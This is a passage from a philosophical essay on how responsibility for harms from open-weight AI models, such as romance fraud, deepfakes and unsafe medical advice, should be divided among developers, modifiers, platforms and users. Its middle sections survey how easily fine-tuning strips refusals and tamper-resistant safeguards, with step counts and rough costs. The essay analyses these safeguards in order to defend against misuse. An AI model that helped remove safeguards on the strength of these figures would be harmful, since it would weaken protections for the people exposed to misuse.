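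Young draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill to explain why being connected to others matters morally. When people act, they rely on others, often strangers in other countries, to do certain things. O'Neill argues that we have obligations to everyone whose activity we take for granted in this way. A laboratory that publishes weights expects volunteers to convert them to run on home computers, and the volunteers rely on laboratories for the weights. The obligations cross borders because these ties do, which makes the argument useful when a Chinese model reaches a European firm through an American platform.

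This argument explains what the participants owe one another better than it explains what they owe the women in the images. The participants did not rely on those women in the same way, except perhaps for their photographs. Young would answer that the women live with the effects of a system that benefits the participants. That seems right for people who gain a lot from the system, but the connection is very weak for people who are barely involved. Someone who downloads an image model to draw birthday cards makes that model slightly more popular, but this hardly seems to give her a serious duty to fight deepfakes.

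Barry and Macdonald distinguish how much a duty requires from how good an excuse people need for ignoring it. The person who makes birthday cards might have a duty so light that almost any excuse would do. If a platform asks a modifier what his fine-tune changed, his duty to reply takes only five minutes to fulfil, but he needs a good reason to ignore it. Connection alone can probably justify duties this small, but a larger duty needs a further basis, such as fault, profit or power.

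### A new ground or a new kind

One could accept all this and still object that Young has only found a new reason for having a familiar kind of responsibility. People already had forward-looking duties without being at fault, as the council does for the junction near the school. Barry and Macdonald come close to this criticism when they say that the central difference between the two models is in their grounds, meaning the facts about people that give them a responsibility. On that reading, Young has added contribution to an unjust structure to the recognized grounds, which already included fault, official position and the ability to help.

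Young partly agrees. She says her idea draws on the ordinary sense in which a teacher or a citizen has responsibilities. Guljar, however, argues that the model is an entirely different framework and that critics are wrong to expect it to work like liability. This argument has some merit. Unlike a teacher marking homework, people under Young's model cannot meet their responsibilities alone or say exactly when they have done enough.

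But those features are not unique. Residents who share a duty to keep a river clean are in much the same position. The criticism seems largely correct, but it does little to weaken Young's argument. The fraud case lacked a reason why strangers who had done nothing clearly wrong should do anything about the next fraud, and a new ground for responsibility would supply one. The criticism would matter more if somebody wanted to enforce the responsibility in court, because a judge couldn't work out from the ground alone what anyone has to do.

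### Whether the powerful can hide

If everyone shares a duty, a rich laboratory can say that it has done its part and that hobbyists should now do theirs. Guljar quotes Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli, who complain that Young's model produces a responsibility "of everyone in general and no one in particular". Clothing companies used this defence for years, pointing to long chains of subcontractors as proof that they could not control conditions in the factories.

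Young replies that shared responsibility need not be equal, and that people with more power to change the process have more of it. The 2005 paper leaves open how to work out the shares. The longer version of *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2006) begins to set out considerations for people deciding what to do, and the later book names power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Guljar argues that these considerations call for practical judgement and were not meant to produce an exact list of tasks.

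McKeown's reply is stronger because it lets people blame a powerful participant that could have acted and didn't. In the deepfake example, a developer that knew its image model would be used this way, and could easily have made that harder, would be to blame even though thousands of other people trained the adapters. Those people would also be to blame, but that would not reduce the developer's share.

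Neither reply makes anyone act. Young expected citizens to publicly hold one another to account. Barry and Macdonald doubt that this will move powerful companies unless weaker people have a practical way to pressure them. The sweatshop campaigners could pressure Nike because it sells shoes to the public and cares about its reputation. A large image-model developer may care about its reputation too. An anonymous account that repackages models has no brand or customers to lose, so shaming it may achieve nothing. Public pressure would therefore tend to fall on the most visible participants, who are often but not always the most influential.

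Barry and Macdonald discuss a legal remedy that the German scholar Gunther Teubner suggested for business networks. Each member would have a duty to coordinate with the others and could be liable for damage caused by a failure to do so. Like Young's model, this is based on the idea that the members can solve the problem only together, but it adds a penalty for refusing to take part. It would suit a platform, a software firm and a clinic, which can find each other and sign agreements, but it is much harder to imagine a court applying it to a thousand hobbyists.

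### Young's model in work on AI

Several philosophers have applied Young's ideas to AI, mostly to biased systems and working conditions. Himmelreich and Lim discuss an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of each patient's treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, the algorithm underestimated their needs. It predicted costs accurately for both groups, so looking for a racist programmer would not have revealed the problem. Himmelreich and Lim conclude that every person and organisation has some responsibility for addressing structural injustice in future, even if none can be blamed for its existence.

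In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) use the social connection model to argue that the duty to make AI fair extends well beyond software engineers. Browne has written a book about who is politically responsible for the social effects of AI, robotics and new reproductive technologies.

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) draws the closest parallel with the sweatshops. Using a 2024 study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, Buddeberg describes workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who label the data that AI companies use for training. Many work very long hours on short contracts, for pay at or below what they need to live on. Few users know that these workers exist, whereas most shoppers have at least heard of sweatshops. AI is also harder to avoid than cheap clothes. Buddeberg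 worries, too, that the largest technology companies now influence the public debate that Young relied on to hold companies to account.

Buddeberg writes about AI in general and doesn't discuss open-weight models. Publishing weights takes some power away from the few companies Buddeberg criticises, and under Young's model that should count in favour of release. But it also spreads power among people who are much harder to find, so the public may have nobody in particular to pressure.

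Buddeberg combines Young with the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share responsibility for discovering common problems and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. This duty is more definite than a general duty to fight injustice, and it applies even to the clinic case, which fits Young's definition poorly. At present, if a fine-tune removes a model's caution about medicines, nobody has the job of telling the clinics that use it. On Apel's view, the laboratory, the platform, the software firm and the clinics should already be discussing who will do this.

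## What each participant is able to do

The laboratory, the platform, the software firm and the clinics need to know what each of them can do before they can agree who should do what. It is unfair to expect a laboratory to prevent all misuse of a model it no longer controls, but it may be fair to require a cheap precaution that works. Researchers have tested developers' precautions much more thoroughly than anyone else's, so any account of what the other participants can do is partly guesswork.

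### Filtering the training data

Refusals are easy to remove partly because the knowledge they withhold stays in the model's weights. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out by deleting documents on a dangerous subject before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on a filtered version of it.

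Their filter has two stages. A simple program searches each document for words from a list of suspicious terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the total. A small AI classifier then screens the rest for documents to discard. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had flagged, roughly 8% of all documents, many of them harmless.

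The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general subjects such as law and history. On the harder of two biology tests, they did no better than chance. The researchers then trained them on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text covering the missing material. The models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text, a rough stand-in for a firm's innocent fine-tuning, restored none of the knowledge.

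These models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what a weapon-maker needs. The method also has a serious gap, because a filtered model answered well when the researchers gave it a scientific abstract containing the answer. In 2025 they thought this mattered little, since anyone who can find a paper can also read it. O'Brien (2026) no longer finds that convincing, because AI agents now not only supply facts but also do much of the work. O'Brien worries that the original paper was too optimistic, and thinks filtering alone can't make open weights safe.

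OpenAI had less success with filtering. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective in gpt-oss. The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI's testers gave their biology version of the model a web browser, so it could look up what the filter had removed. OpenAI may also have removed less, but developers rarely publish how much they filtered.

Some evidence suggests that filtering works better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models got worse at viral proteins but not at others, and performance on viral proteins tended to drop more in larger models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with occasional training in reverse on unwanted text, which made the model worse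 at predicting that text. They used medical articles as a harmless substitute for dangerous ones. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning as one that was only filtered. But both studies used models hundreds of times smaller than the leading open-weight ones.

In October 2026, Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general programming skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. It still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, so the new model added some hacking ability to what was already available, though less than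 it would have without the filtering.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a lot of extra training. Whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking was already in the weights when that training began, which may be why the filtering made only a modest difference. Filtering works best if it starts before any training, when the developer may not yet know how capable the model will be.

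Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for niche topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Hacking is difficult to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Neither of the two invented cases involves anything a developer could sensibly filter out. A romance fraudster needs persuasive letters, and a model that couldn't write them would also be useless for many other tasks. The patient in the clinic case needed a model with more information about drug interactions, or at least one that prompted for a list of what else she was taking.

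### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also train a finished model so that its safeguards survive later changes. According to published figures, such safeguards withstand anywhere from a few dozen to 10,000 steps of further training. Each step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. The last figure below comes from O'Brien and colleagues, and the others come from Casper and colleagues.

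| Safeguard | Further training it withstood | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and methods for making a model forget | Dozens of steps | Various researchers |
| Training designed to resist changes | Thousands or tens of thousands of examples | Usually its inventors |
| Training designed to resist changes | Several hundred steps | Outside researchers |
| Filtering before training | 10,000 steps, with partial recovery of the knowledge | Its inventors |

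Part of the disagreement comes from using different units. At 16 examples per step, as in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, 10,000 examples is 625 steps. An inventor who reports examples and an outside tester who reports steps may have found the same thing. But inventors also tend to test against the kinds of tampering they had in mind, while outsiders try other kinds.

The figure for filtering differs in meaning from the others. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models had regained some of the knowledge but were still behind. This figure also comes from the method's inventors, so outsiders may yet lower it. Outsiders can easily check it because the inventors have published their models.

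Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would not much hinder someone with money. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for about 17 hours on two high-end chips to try to restore the missing knowledge. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, that is about $100, though a larger model would cost more. Because fine-tuning costs so little, Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet build in enough resistance to matter. Collecting suitable training text may be harder than paying for the computing, however. Methods that resist fine-tuning for longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Once one person succeeds and shares the result, everyone else can download it.

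A safeguard too weak to stop a determined attacker might still survive a firm's ordinary fine-tuning, and that would have been enough to protect the patient in the clinic case. The main alternative to filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, a method applied after training, quickly stopped working when they trained the model on Wikipedia text. Filtering survived, but it only removes knowledge, so it can't make a model cautious. Nobody seems to have a proven way to make a model's caution about medicines survive fine-tuning, so the $200,000 precaution in the negligence example is still hypothetical. For now, the laboratory could do more good by publishing test questions that help a software firm notice when fine-tuning has removed that caution.

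### Testing, delaying and tracing a release

Before release, a developer can test how its model behaves after modification. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests. They read the technical reports for popular 2025 models from ten organisations. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, one reported tests of modified versions, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tools for tracing derivatives. For the image and video models that people often use for deepfakes, only the developers of Flux and Alibaba's Wan mentioned safer training data. Developers may do more than they report.

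OpenAI's tests were expensive because they simulated a well-funded attacker. For much less money, a laboratory could learn a lot about how ordinary customers' fine-tuning affects its model by fine-tuning it on a few harmless datasets and repeating its usual safety tests after each. If one of the datasets had consisted of short, friendly replies to patients, the laboratory in the clinic case would probably have seen the model's caution disappear. Casper and colleagues also want developers to test the effects of merging and compression, which can weaken safeguards too.

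In a staged release, a developer first offers the model through its own servers and publishes the weights later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their test results on 23 July. They could run only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on 41 tasks. Moonshot then released the weights as promised, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it again planned a gap of up to eleven days between launching the model and publishing the weights.

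Eleven days may be enough to find an obvious problem, but it is hardly enough to fix it and test the fix. A delay of several months would be more useful, because defenders could use the hosted model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had the weights. The developer would, however, run a greater risk of a competitor publishing first. Testing during the delay protects the public only if the developer is willing to cancel the release, and Moonshot doesn't seem to have said what result would have made it cancel.

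Casper and colleagues describe some halfway arrangements. A developer can, for example, keep part of the model on its own servers, but this makes the model slower and may not keep that part secret. It can also tie the model to particular hardware, but this needs specialised equipment that small developers may not be able to afford.

A developer can try to trace derivatives of its model after release. It can put a hidden mark in the weights, but ordinary fine-tuning, merging or compression can make many such marks undetectable. Comparing two models' weights to see whether they are related takes little compute, but comparing every model on Hugging Face with every other is not feasible. Current methods also can't properly handle models with several parents. Tracing is much easier for an investigator who has one suspect model and a short list of possible parents.

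Tracing doesn't prevent the first injury, but it could help prevent later ones. If the laboratory learned that fine-tuning removes its model's caution, it could search for medical derivatives and warn the people who made them. Uploaders could make this much easier by recording the parent model correctly, which takes a few seconds.

### What modifiers can do

The software firm in the clinic case can test its model before and after fine-tuning, and can add examples of cautious answers to its training data. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that adding safety examples reduced the damage from fine-tuning but did not eliminate it. Neither precaution is expensive. The firm also knows that its model is for patients, which the laboratory cannot know.

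The hobbyist has a harder task, because he and the fraudster both want a character who never drops the act. He could try to train the model to step out of character when the user mentions a real recipient, but a fraudster can avoid mentioning one. He can at least describe the risk on the model's page. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Arditi, who would like more research on customising models without removing nearly all their restrictions. That would help people like the hobbyist, who wants better villains but doesn't need help with hacking.

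Some modifiers want to remove all of a model's restrictions. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program that does this, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist, agrees that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. A modifier who mainly wants to help researchers could give the model only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. That would keep most of the benefit Weidmann describes, but the checks would take time, and few volunteers would want to do them.

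### Licences that restrict use

A developer or modifier can publish a model under a licence that forbids certain uses. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang think such licences may have little practical effect because they are hard to enforce. Their paper, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, reports on a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with GitHub in April 2024. If the hobbyist's model had a licence that required screening of customers, the chat firm might comply because it can be identified and has something to lose. The licence would be very unlikely to influence the fraudster, who is already breaking the criminal law.

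The restrictions also tend to disappear as people modify models. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent and child models on Hugging Face and found that 15% of the children, or about 48,000, had a different licence from their parent. Most of the changes were from commercial or restrictive licences to more permissive ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence. When derivatives of Gemma carry a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions.

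Some of these changes are harmless, and a model's page may give the wrong licence by mistake. But the chat firm would probably read only the page of the model it installs. If that page lists the licence as MIT, the firm has no reason to suspect that the original developer prohibited anything. Laufer and colleagues suggest that social and commercial pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

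A platform could automatically prevent many uploaders from dropping the licence of the model they built on. When an uploader names this parent model, the platform could copy its licence by default and ask for a reason if the uploader changes it. This wouldn't help with the many models whose uploaders name no parent.

### What modifiers think they owe

In 2022 David Gray Widder and colleagues published interviews with people who worked on an open-source program for making deepfakes. Many of them relied on the free software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. They also tended to believe that technology is neutral and that somebody would have built the program anyway. Widder and colleagues noticed that contributors could easily scrutinise harms caused by faults in the software because it was open, but found it much harder to address harms caused by people using it as intended.

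*Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people living in the United States who fine-tune image models for their own interest, many of them to draw anime characters or realistic portraits. They generally supported rules against explicit harms but complained that they had no clear way to check whether a model was safe. They were also unsure how much responsibility belonged to them and how much to upstream developers or downstream users. In practice they relied on their own judgement and on what their audience told them.

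The interviewees took their sense of responsibility more from the communities where they share models than from platforms' policies. They used tools such as watermarks and source credits largely to protect themselves and build a reputation. A platform might therefore get better documentation by displaying the modifier's name and notes on every later copy of a model than by threatening to delete models without notes.

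Neither study is good evidence about people who remove refusals from language models or make sexual images of strangers. Such people seem unlikely to volunteer for an interview of over an hour about responsible practice. The 2026 interviews are encouraging about people like the hobbyist in the fraud case, who may well be willing to do a small task if a platform or a community they respect tells them what it is.

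### Screening before repackaging

Srikumar and colleagues put people who adapt models and people who optimise them for different hardware in one category. Redistributors have a narrower task than modifiers, but they can still check what they are converting. They can read the model's description in a minute, or have a program do it. They could also ask the model a few dozen standard questions before and after compression. This comparison would be worthwhile even for ordinary models, because compression can accidentally weaken safeguards.

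One account has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind. If the test questions took five minutes per model on a chip that rents for $2 an hour, testing all the models would have cost about $4,300. That is a lot for a volunteer but very little for a platform, which could offer the test free to its busiest redistributors.

The benefit of screening would be limited, because that account supplied less than 5% of the copies of safety-removed models that 10a Labs counted. The two other large suppliers either take requests or seemed to choose such models by their descriptions, so they would learn little from a test. Screening helps people who spread these models unknowingly and would rather not, but it can't stop someone who is happy to spread them.

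Nearly all redistributors could at least copy the original model's warnings, licence and list of known changes to the new page. In the fraud case, the volunteer is the last person to handle the model before the chat firm installs it, so any warning he leaves out is unlikely to reach the firm.

### Platform rules and removals

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to damage computer systems, break into them or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" in July 2026. Such a label doesn't prove that a model violates the policy, because its maker may have intended it for fiction or research. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. According to 何, other models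 from the same uploader stayed on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

If a platform acts mainly on models' descriptions, uploaders have a reason to make them vaguer. Judging a model by its behaviour means running it, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody yet has a good way to do that for thousands of models of different designs. But most models get very little use, so a platform could test a text generator only once it passes, say, 1,000 downloads. It would miss the obscure models this way, but few people use those.

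Hugging Face has more control over the programs that it runs on its own servers. In July 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics reported that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools there would undress a woman in an image when plainly asked, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The 3% figure must come from a larger sample. AI Forensics urged the company to strengthen its moderation (ABC Color, 2026, *Hugging Face bajo la lupa*). France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police service for reporting online crime (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

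Srikumar and colleagues note that a host that lets people run models on its platform may be able to monitor use much as an application builder can. Hugging Face does more than store files when it runs image editors on its servers. It could add a filter to every one of them, or refuse to run those without one.

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from payment companies and citing new laws. Two months later 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number of celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Many of the others may have become harder to find, or people may be sharing them privately. Without figures for downloads or images before and after the ban, it is impossible to say how much abuse it prevented.

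Payment companies could influence Civitai because it takes money from its users, but they have no similar leverage over a volunteer who gives models away. They are also not accountable to anyone in particular for the rules they impose, and a company that finds a whole category of content troublesome may cut off lawful uses along with the harmful ones.

Ollama, a registry from which programmers can install a model with a single command, has offered models with "uncensored" in their names in its own library. It would lose almost nothing by removing them. Programmers could still get such models elsewhere with a little more effort, but if 10a Labs is right that builders use whatever is easiest to install, many would not bother. Ollama could instead keep the models and show a warning before installation, which would be better for researchers but would discourage fewer other people.

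Strict rules on public sites may push modifiers into private groups, where those sites can't inspect their models. Of the 19 people Kang and colleagues interviewed, 12 already shared models in private groups on Discord, a chat service, and six of those shared them nowhere else. But a model in a private group reaches fewer people, and the chat firm in the fraud case would probably never have come across it.

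### Filters and monitoring in applications

A firm that offers an open-weight model as a chat service can filter requests and answers, and its customers can't remove the filter because both it and the model run on the firm's computers. The laboratory that released the model gave up this control, since anyone who runs the model at home can leave the filter out. The firm doesn't need to build its own filter, because Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published models for this purpose.

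Filters work best when a single message is plainly harmful, such as a request for a sexual image of a named woman. Romance fraud is harder to spot because each message may look like an ordinary love letter or a scene from a novel. The firm would have to look for patterns over time, such as one customer courting thirty people at once, pasting in their replies and steering every conversation towards money.

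Suppose the firm has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 are fraudsters, and its monitoring catches 80% of fraudsters but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 16 fraudsters and about 100 innocent people. Closing all those accounts automatically would be unfair, so someone has to review each one. At ten minutes each, that takes about 19 hours, which even a small firm can manage. The loss of privacy is a bigger problem, because an employee would read the intimate conversations of about 100 people who did nothing wrong. The firm could lessen this harm by telling customers about the monitoring and showing reviewers only the suspicious passages.

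The clinic has an easier job. It can add a rule outside the model, so that any question about taking a medicine brings up the pharmacist's phone number or a form asking what else the patient takes. The rule would work no matter how the software firm had tuned the model. It would annoy some patients whose questions are harmless. It would also miss questions phrased in unexpected ways, so the clinic should still test the model, and repeat those tests whenever the software firm sends an update.

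These measures work only if the application runs on the builder's computers. Many of the programs that 10a Labs found on GitHub are for people to install on their own machines. The builder of such a program can include a filter and switch it on by default, which protects users who want protection. But the builder can't see how anyone uses the program or stop a user from removing the filter. If a fraudster runs both the program and the model at home, the builder can't stop him, and anyone who wants to has to rely on the dating sites where he meets victims and the banks that move their money.

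## How to divide the duties

The chat firm could close the next fraudster's account, the bank could query his victim's transfer, and the volunteer could put a warning on the model's page. This doesn't settle which of them ought to act, and if each waits for the others, the fraud goes ahead. Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding who should act in such cases. The rules mostly lead to the same conclusions about businesses such as the chat firm and the clinic, but to very different conclusions about the volunteer.

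### Connections to the person who needs help

The political philosopher David Miller asks who has remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right. He is mainly concerned with what nations owe to people in other countries. *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities* (Brooks, 2011) quotes the theory's premise that it is "morally intolerable" for suffering to continue if someone could relieve it. We therefore have to hold some person or group responsible for relieving it.

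Miller looks for connections between the person in need and the people who might help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) lists them, and all six appear in the fraud case:

- **Moral responsibility.** The fraudster is to blame for his victim's loss.
- **Outcome responsibility.** The hobbyist chose to publish a model that never breaks character. Easier deception is a result of that choice, even if he did nothing blameworthy.
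- **Causal responsibility.** Somebody wrote the compression program that the volunteer used, and so played a part in the chain of events, but hardly more than that.
- **Benefit.** The chat firm earned money from the fraudster's subscription.
- **Capacity.** The bank can stop the transfer.
- **Community.** The victim's family and friends have ties to her that strangers lack.

Any of these connections can single someone out, and several people may be connected to the same victim. In a thesis on Miller's theory, Dzah interprets it as giving the six factors equal weight and considering them together. But just counting connections would be a mistake, because they vary so much in strength. The bank's ability to stop the transfer matters far more than the programmer's small part in causing the harm.

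People who accept the whole list can still disagree about the facts. Iwaki (2021) uses Miller's theory to argue that the world's rich have a remedial duty because they contribute to, and benefit from, the causes of poverty and environmental damage. Miller seems to deny this connection. Similarly, the laboratory could accept that benefit creates a duty but deny that it gains anything from fraud.

Capacity seems to be the simplest basis for assigning a duty. If a child is drowning, the strongest swimmer on the beach should go in. But *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) describes Miller's objection that capacity mixes up how effective someone's help would be with how much of a burden helping would be for them. Suppose the volunteer could prevent ten frauds a year by checking every model himself, but this would take 200 hours of his free time. The platform could prevent eight with an automatic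 check that costs it $5,000. The volunteer would be more effective, but it seems fairer to ask the platform.

### Four things to consider

Young's last book distinguishes more clearly between how effective people can be and how hard it is for them to act. It gives them four things to consider when deciding what to do about an injustice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains using the clothing trade. The first is power, which means people should work where they have the most influence over the process, perhaps by concentrating on a few important companies. Another is privilege, which concerns how easily someone can bear the burden of change. A middle-class shopper can switch to more expensive clothes, but a shopper on the minimum wage may not be able to.

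People also differ in their interest in ending the injustice. For this reason, Young includes the garment workers themselves among those who share responsibility, except when resisting would demand extraordinary sacrifices. Finally, some people have collective ability because they already belong to a union, a student association, a church or a group of shareholders that can act together.

Miller's connections are meant to help us decide whom to hold responsible, whereas Young addresses people deciding what they themselves should do. Her approach suits a willing participant with limited time but is less reliable for an unwilling one, because a platform that assesses its own power has an obvious reason to underestimate it. But other people can ask the same four questions about the platform, and Young expected them to challenge its answers.

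### Duties that come with a role

Robin Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, thinks Young's model can be improved. Zheng holds that people are responsible for structural injustice through their social roles, such as parent, colleague, employer or citizen. A role comes with expectations, but people have some freedom in how they meet them. Zheng wants people to be guided by an ideal of what the role could be and to push against its usual limits. If enough people do this throughout a system, they can change it.

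An engineer at the laboratory could insist on testing fine-tuned versions before release, and the person who buys software for the clinic could refuse a model that comes without test results. Both can start with the work they already do, so neither has to choose among thousands of good causes.

Zheng's account is harder to apply to a hobby. Most people have some idea of what a good doctor or employer does, but there is no settled idea of a good repackager. Among volunteers, the ideal may simply be to convert every popular model within a day. Mara Marin argues instead that duties come from people's positions in a structure, not from their social roles. Using the "wages for housework" campaign as an example, Marin argues that people should act in ways that disrupt the structure. On this view, the volunteer has a responsibility simply because he stands between the people who make models and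 the people who install them. He could disrupt the usual practice by refusing to convert any model that comes without a description of its maker's changes.

### Responsibility follows control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026) proposes a rule specifically for open-weight models: whoever controls a decision should be responsible for it. Developers control training, testing and release. Platforms control what they display about a model's origin and which files they check. The people who build products control what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and what the system records. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

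Buytaert, who founded the free website-building program Drupal, compares open-weight models to it. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the project is not responsible merely because its code was involved. But the project controls how it handles security flaws, so it keeps them private until a fix is ready and then tells site owners to upgrade. Driving laws divide duties similarly. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

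Modifiers matter most in both invented cases, but Buytaert doesn't give them separate duties. The rule easily covers them, because they control the training examples and the description of the result. Under the rule, a developer also can't escape its duties by giving up control, because Buytaert holds it responsible for the decision to release the model.

Even so, Buytaert would let a government block a release only if the release would make a catastrophe much easier than existing tools do and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Fraud and ordinary product failures don't count as catastrophes, so the laboratory in either case could publish its model. Buytaert firmly favours open weights, but someone who worries more about them could accept the general rule and set a lower threshold.

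### Responsible by default

Luciano Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, starts by holding everyone responsible and then lets some people off. The method is for harms that result from many actions, none of which is bad in itself. The clinic case fits this description well:

1. Identify the harm. Patients are getting unsafe advice about medicines.
2. Identify the network of people and organisations that caused it, which includes at least the laboratory, the software firm and the clinic.
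3. Treat each member of the network as fully responsible by default, whatever they intended.
4. Allow exceptions. Another firm that fine-tuned the same base model can show that the clinic never used its version.
5. Correct the situation, check the result, and repeat the process until the result is acceptable.

Floridi borrows the idea from the training of neural networks, in which a program works backwards from an error to adjust the weights. A society makes its adjustments through laws, codes of conduct and incentives. Repeating the process matters because a correction can change who is in the network. If the clinic replaces the assistant with one from another supplier, the next round has to include that supplier.

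If three members of a group are each fully responsible for a harm, it doesn't follow that each owes a third of the compensation, or all of it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not to be cut up "like a pie". If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, neither is less responsible because the other also fired.

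Two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court show how the exceptions can work. Dutch law allows two cyclists to ride side by side if they don't endanger anyone. In 1948 the court held that when a third joins them, all three are entirely responsible, because any of them could easily correct the violation by dropping back. In 1931 the court ruled on a stretch of river where three boats could moor side by side. A fourth had tied up next to them, and the court held only the fourth responsible, because it was much harder for the other three to correct the violation.

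The boat and cyclist cases differ in how easily the earlier arrivals could correct the situation. Order of arrival doesn't explain the difference, because the third cyclist arrived last, just as the last boat did. Floridi also allows for cases in between. One of the three moored boats might be able to move easily, or the two cyclists might be chained together and on their way to a locksmith. In such cases, Floridi suggests making people responsible in proportion to their ability to avoid the bad result.

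In the clinic case, the clinic and the software firm are both like the cyclists, because the clinic can make its assistant show the pharmacist's phone number and the firm can retrain its model and send an update. The laboratory is like the moored boat in that it can't change the firm's copy, but it can easily publish a warning about fine-tuning. So the test works better for assigning each precaution separately than for deciding who is responsible for the whole harm.

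Floridi expects the method to prevent harm mainly because everyone knows about it in advance. Cyclists watch for a third rider because they know they could all be fined. This requires what logicians call common knowledge, where everyone knows the rule, knows that the others know it, and so on. Most people who share models lack this knowledge. A platform could create some of it by stating on its upload page what it expects of modifiers, redistributors and the businesses that use their work.

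### The six roles compared

The table applies the rules to the six roles. For each role, it lists the most relevant of Miller's connections and Young's considerations, an example of what someone following an ideal of the role might do, what that person controls, and how easily they can correct a problem.

| Role | Connections | Considerations | Ideal of the role | Control | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
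| Developer | Outcome, capacity | Power, often privilege | Tests modified versions and warns others | Training, release, documentation | Easy before release, hard afterwards |
| Modifier | Outcome | Power over one derivative | Tests and describes the change | Training examples, model page | Easy until others copy the model |
| Redistributor | Causal, capacity | Sometimes great power, often little privilege | Passes on warnings | Which models to convert, their pages | Easy for new files |
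| Host | Capacity, often benefit | Power, privilege, collective ability | Records origins and answers complaints | Listings, default settings, removals | Easy on its own site |
| Application builder | Outcome, benefit, capacity | Power over the product | Protects customers and the people they deal with | Filters, accounts, permissions | Easy on its own servers |
| User | Moral, if misuse is deliberate | Interest, if the user is the person harmed | Uses the product honestly and reports faults | Requests and what follows from them | Easy for a fraudster, hard for a patient |

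In the fraud case, all the rules give the chat firm a duty to prevent the next fraud. It chose to sell unscreened access, collects the subscription fees, and controls the accounts, which it can start monitoring without anyone's permission. The platform contributed less to the fraud, but it can change what thousands of uploaders and builders see.

The laboratory's duties depend on which rule is used. If responsibility follows control, the laboratory should publish a warning and take more care over its next release, but it has little responsibility for copies it can't reach. If capacity or privilege matters too, it might also owe money or staff time, for example to help with tests on the platform. That seems reasonable for a company that earns a lot from its models' popularity, but much less so for a university group that released one model for research.

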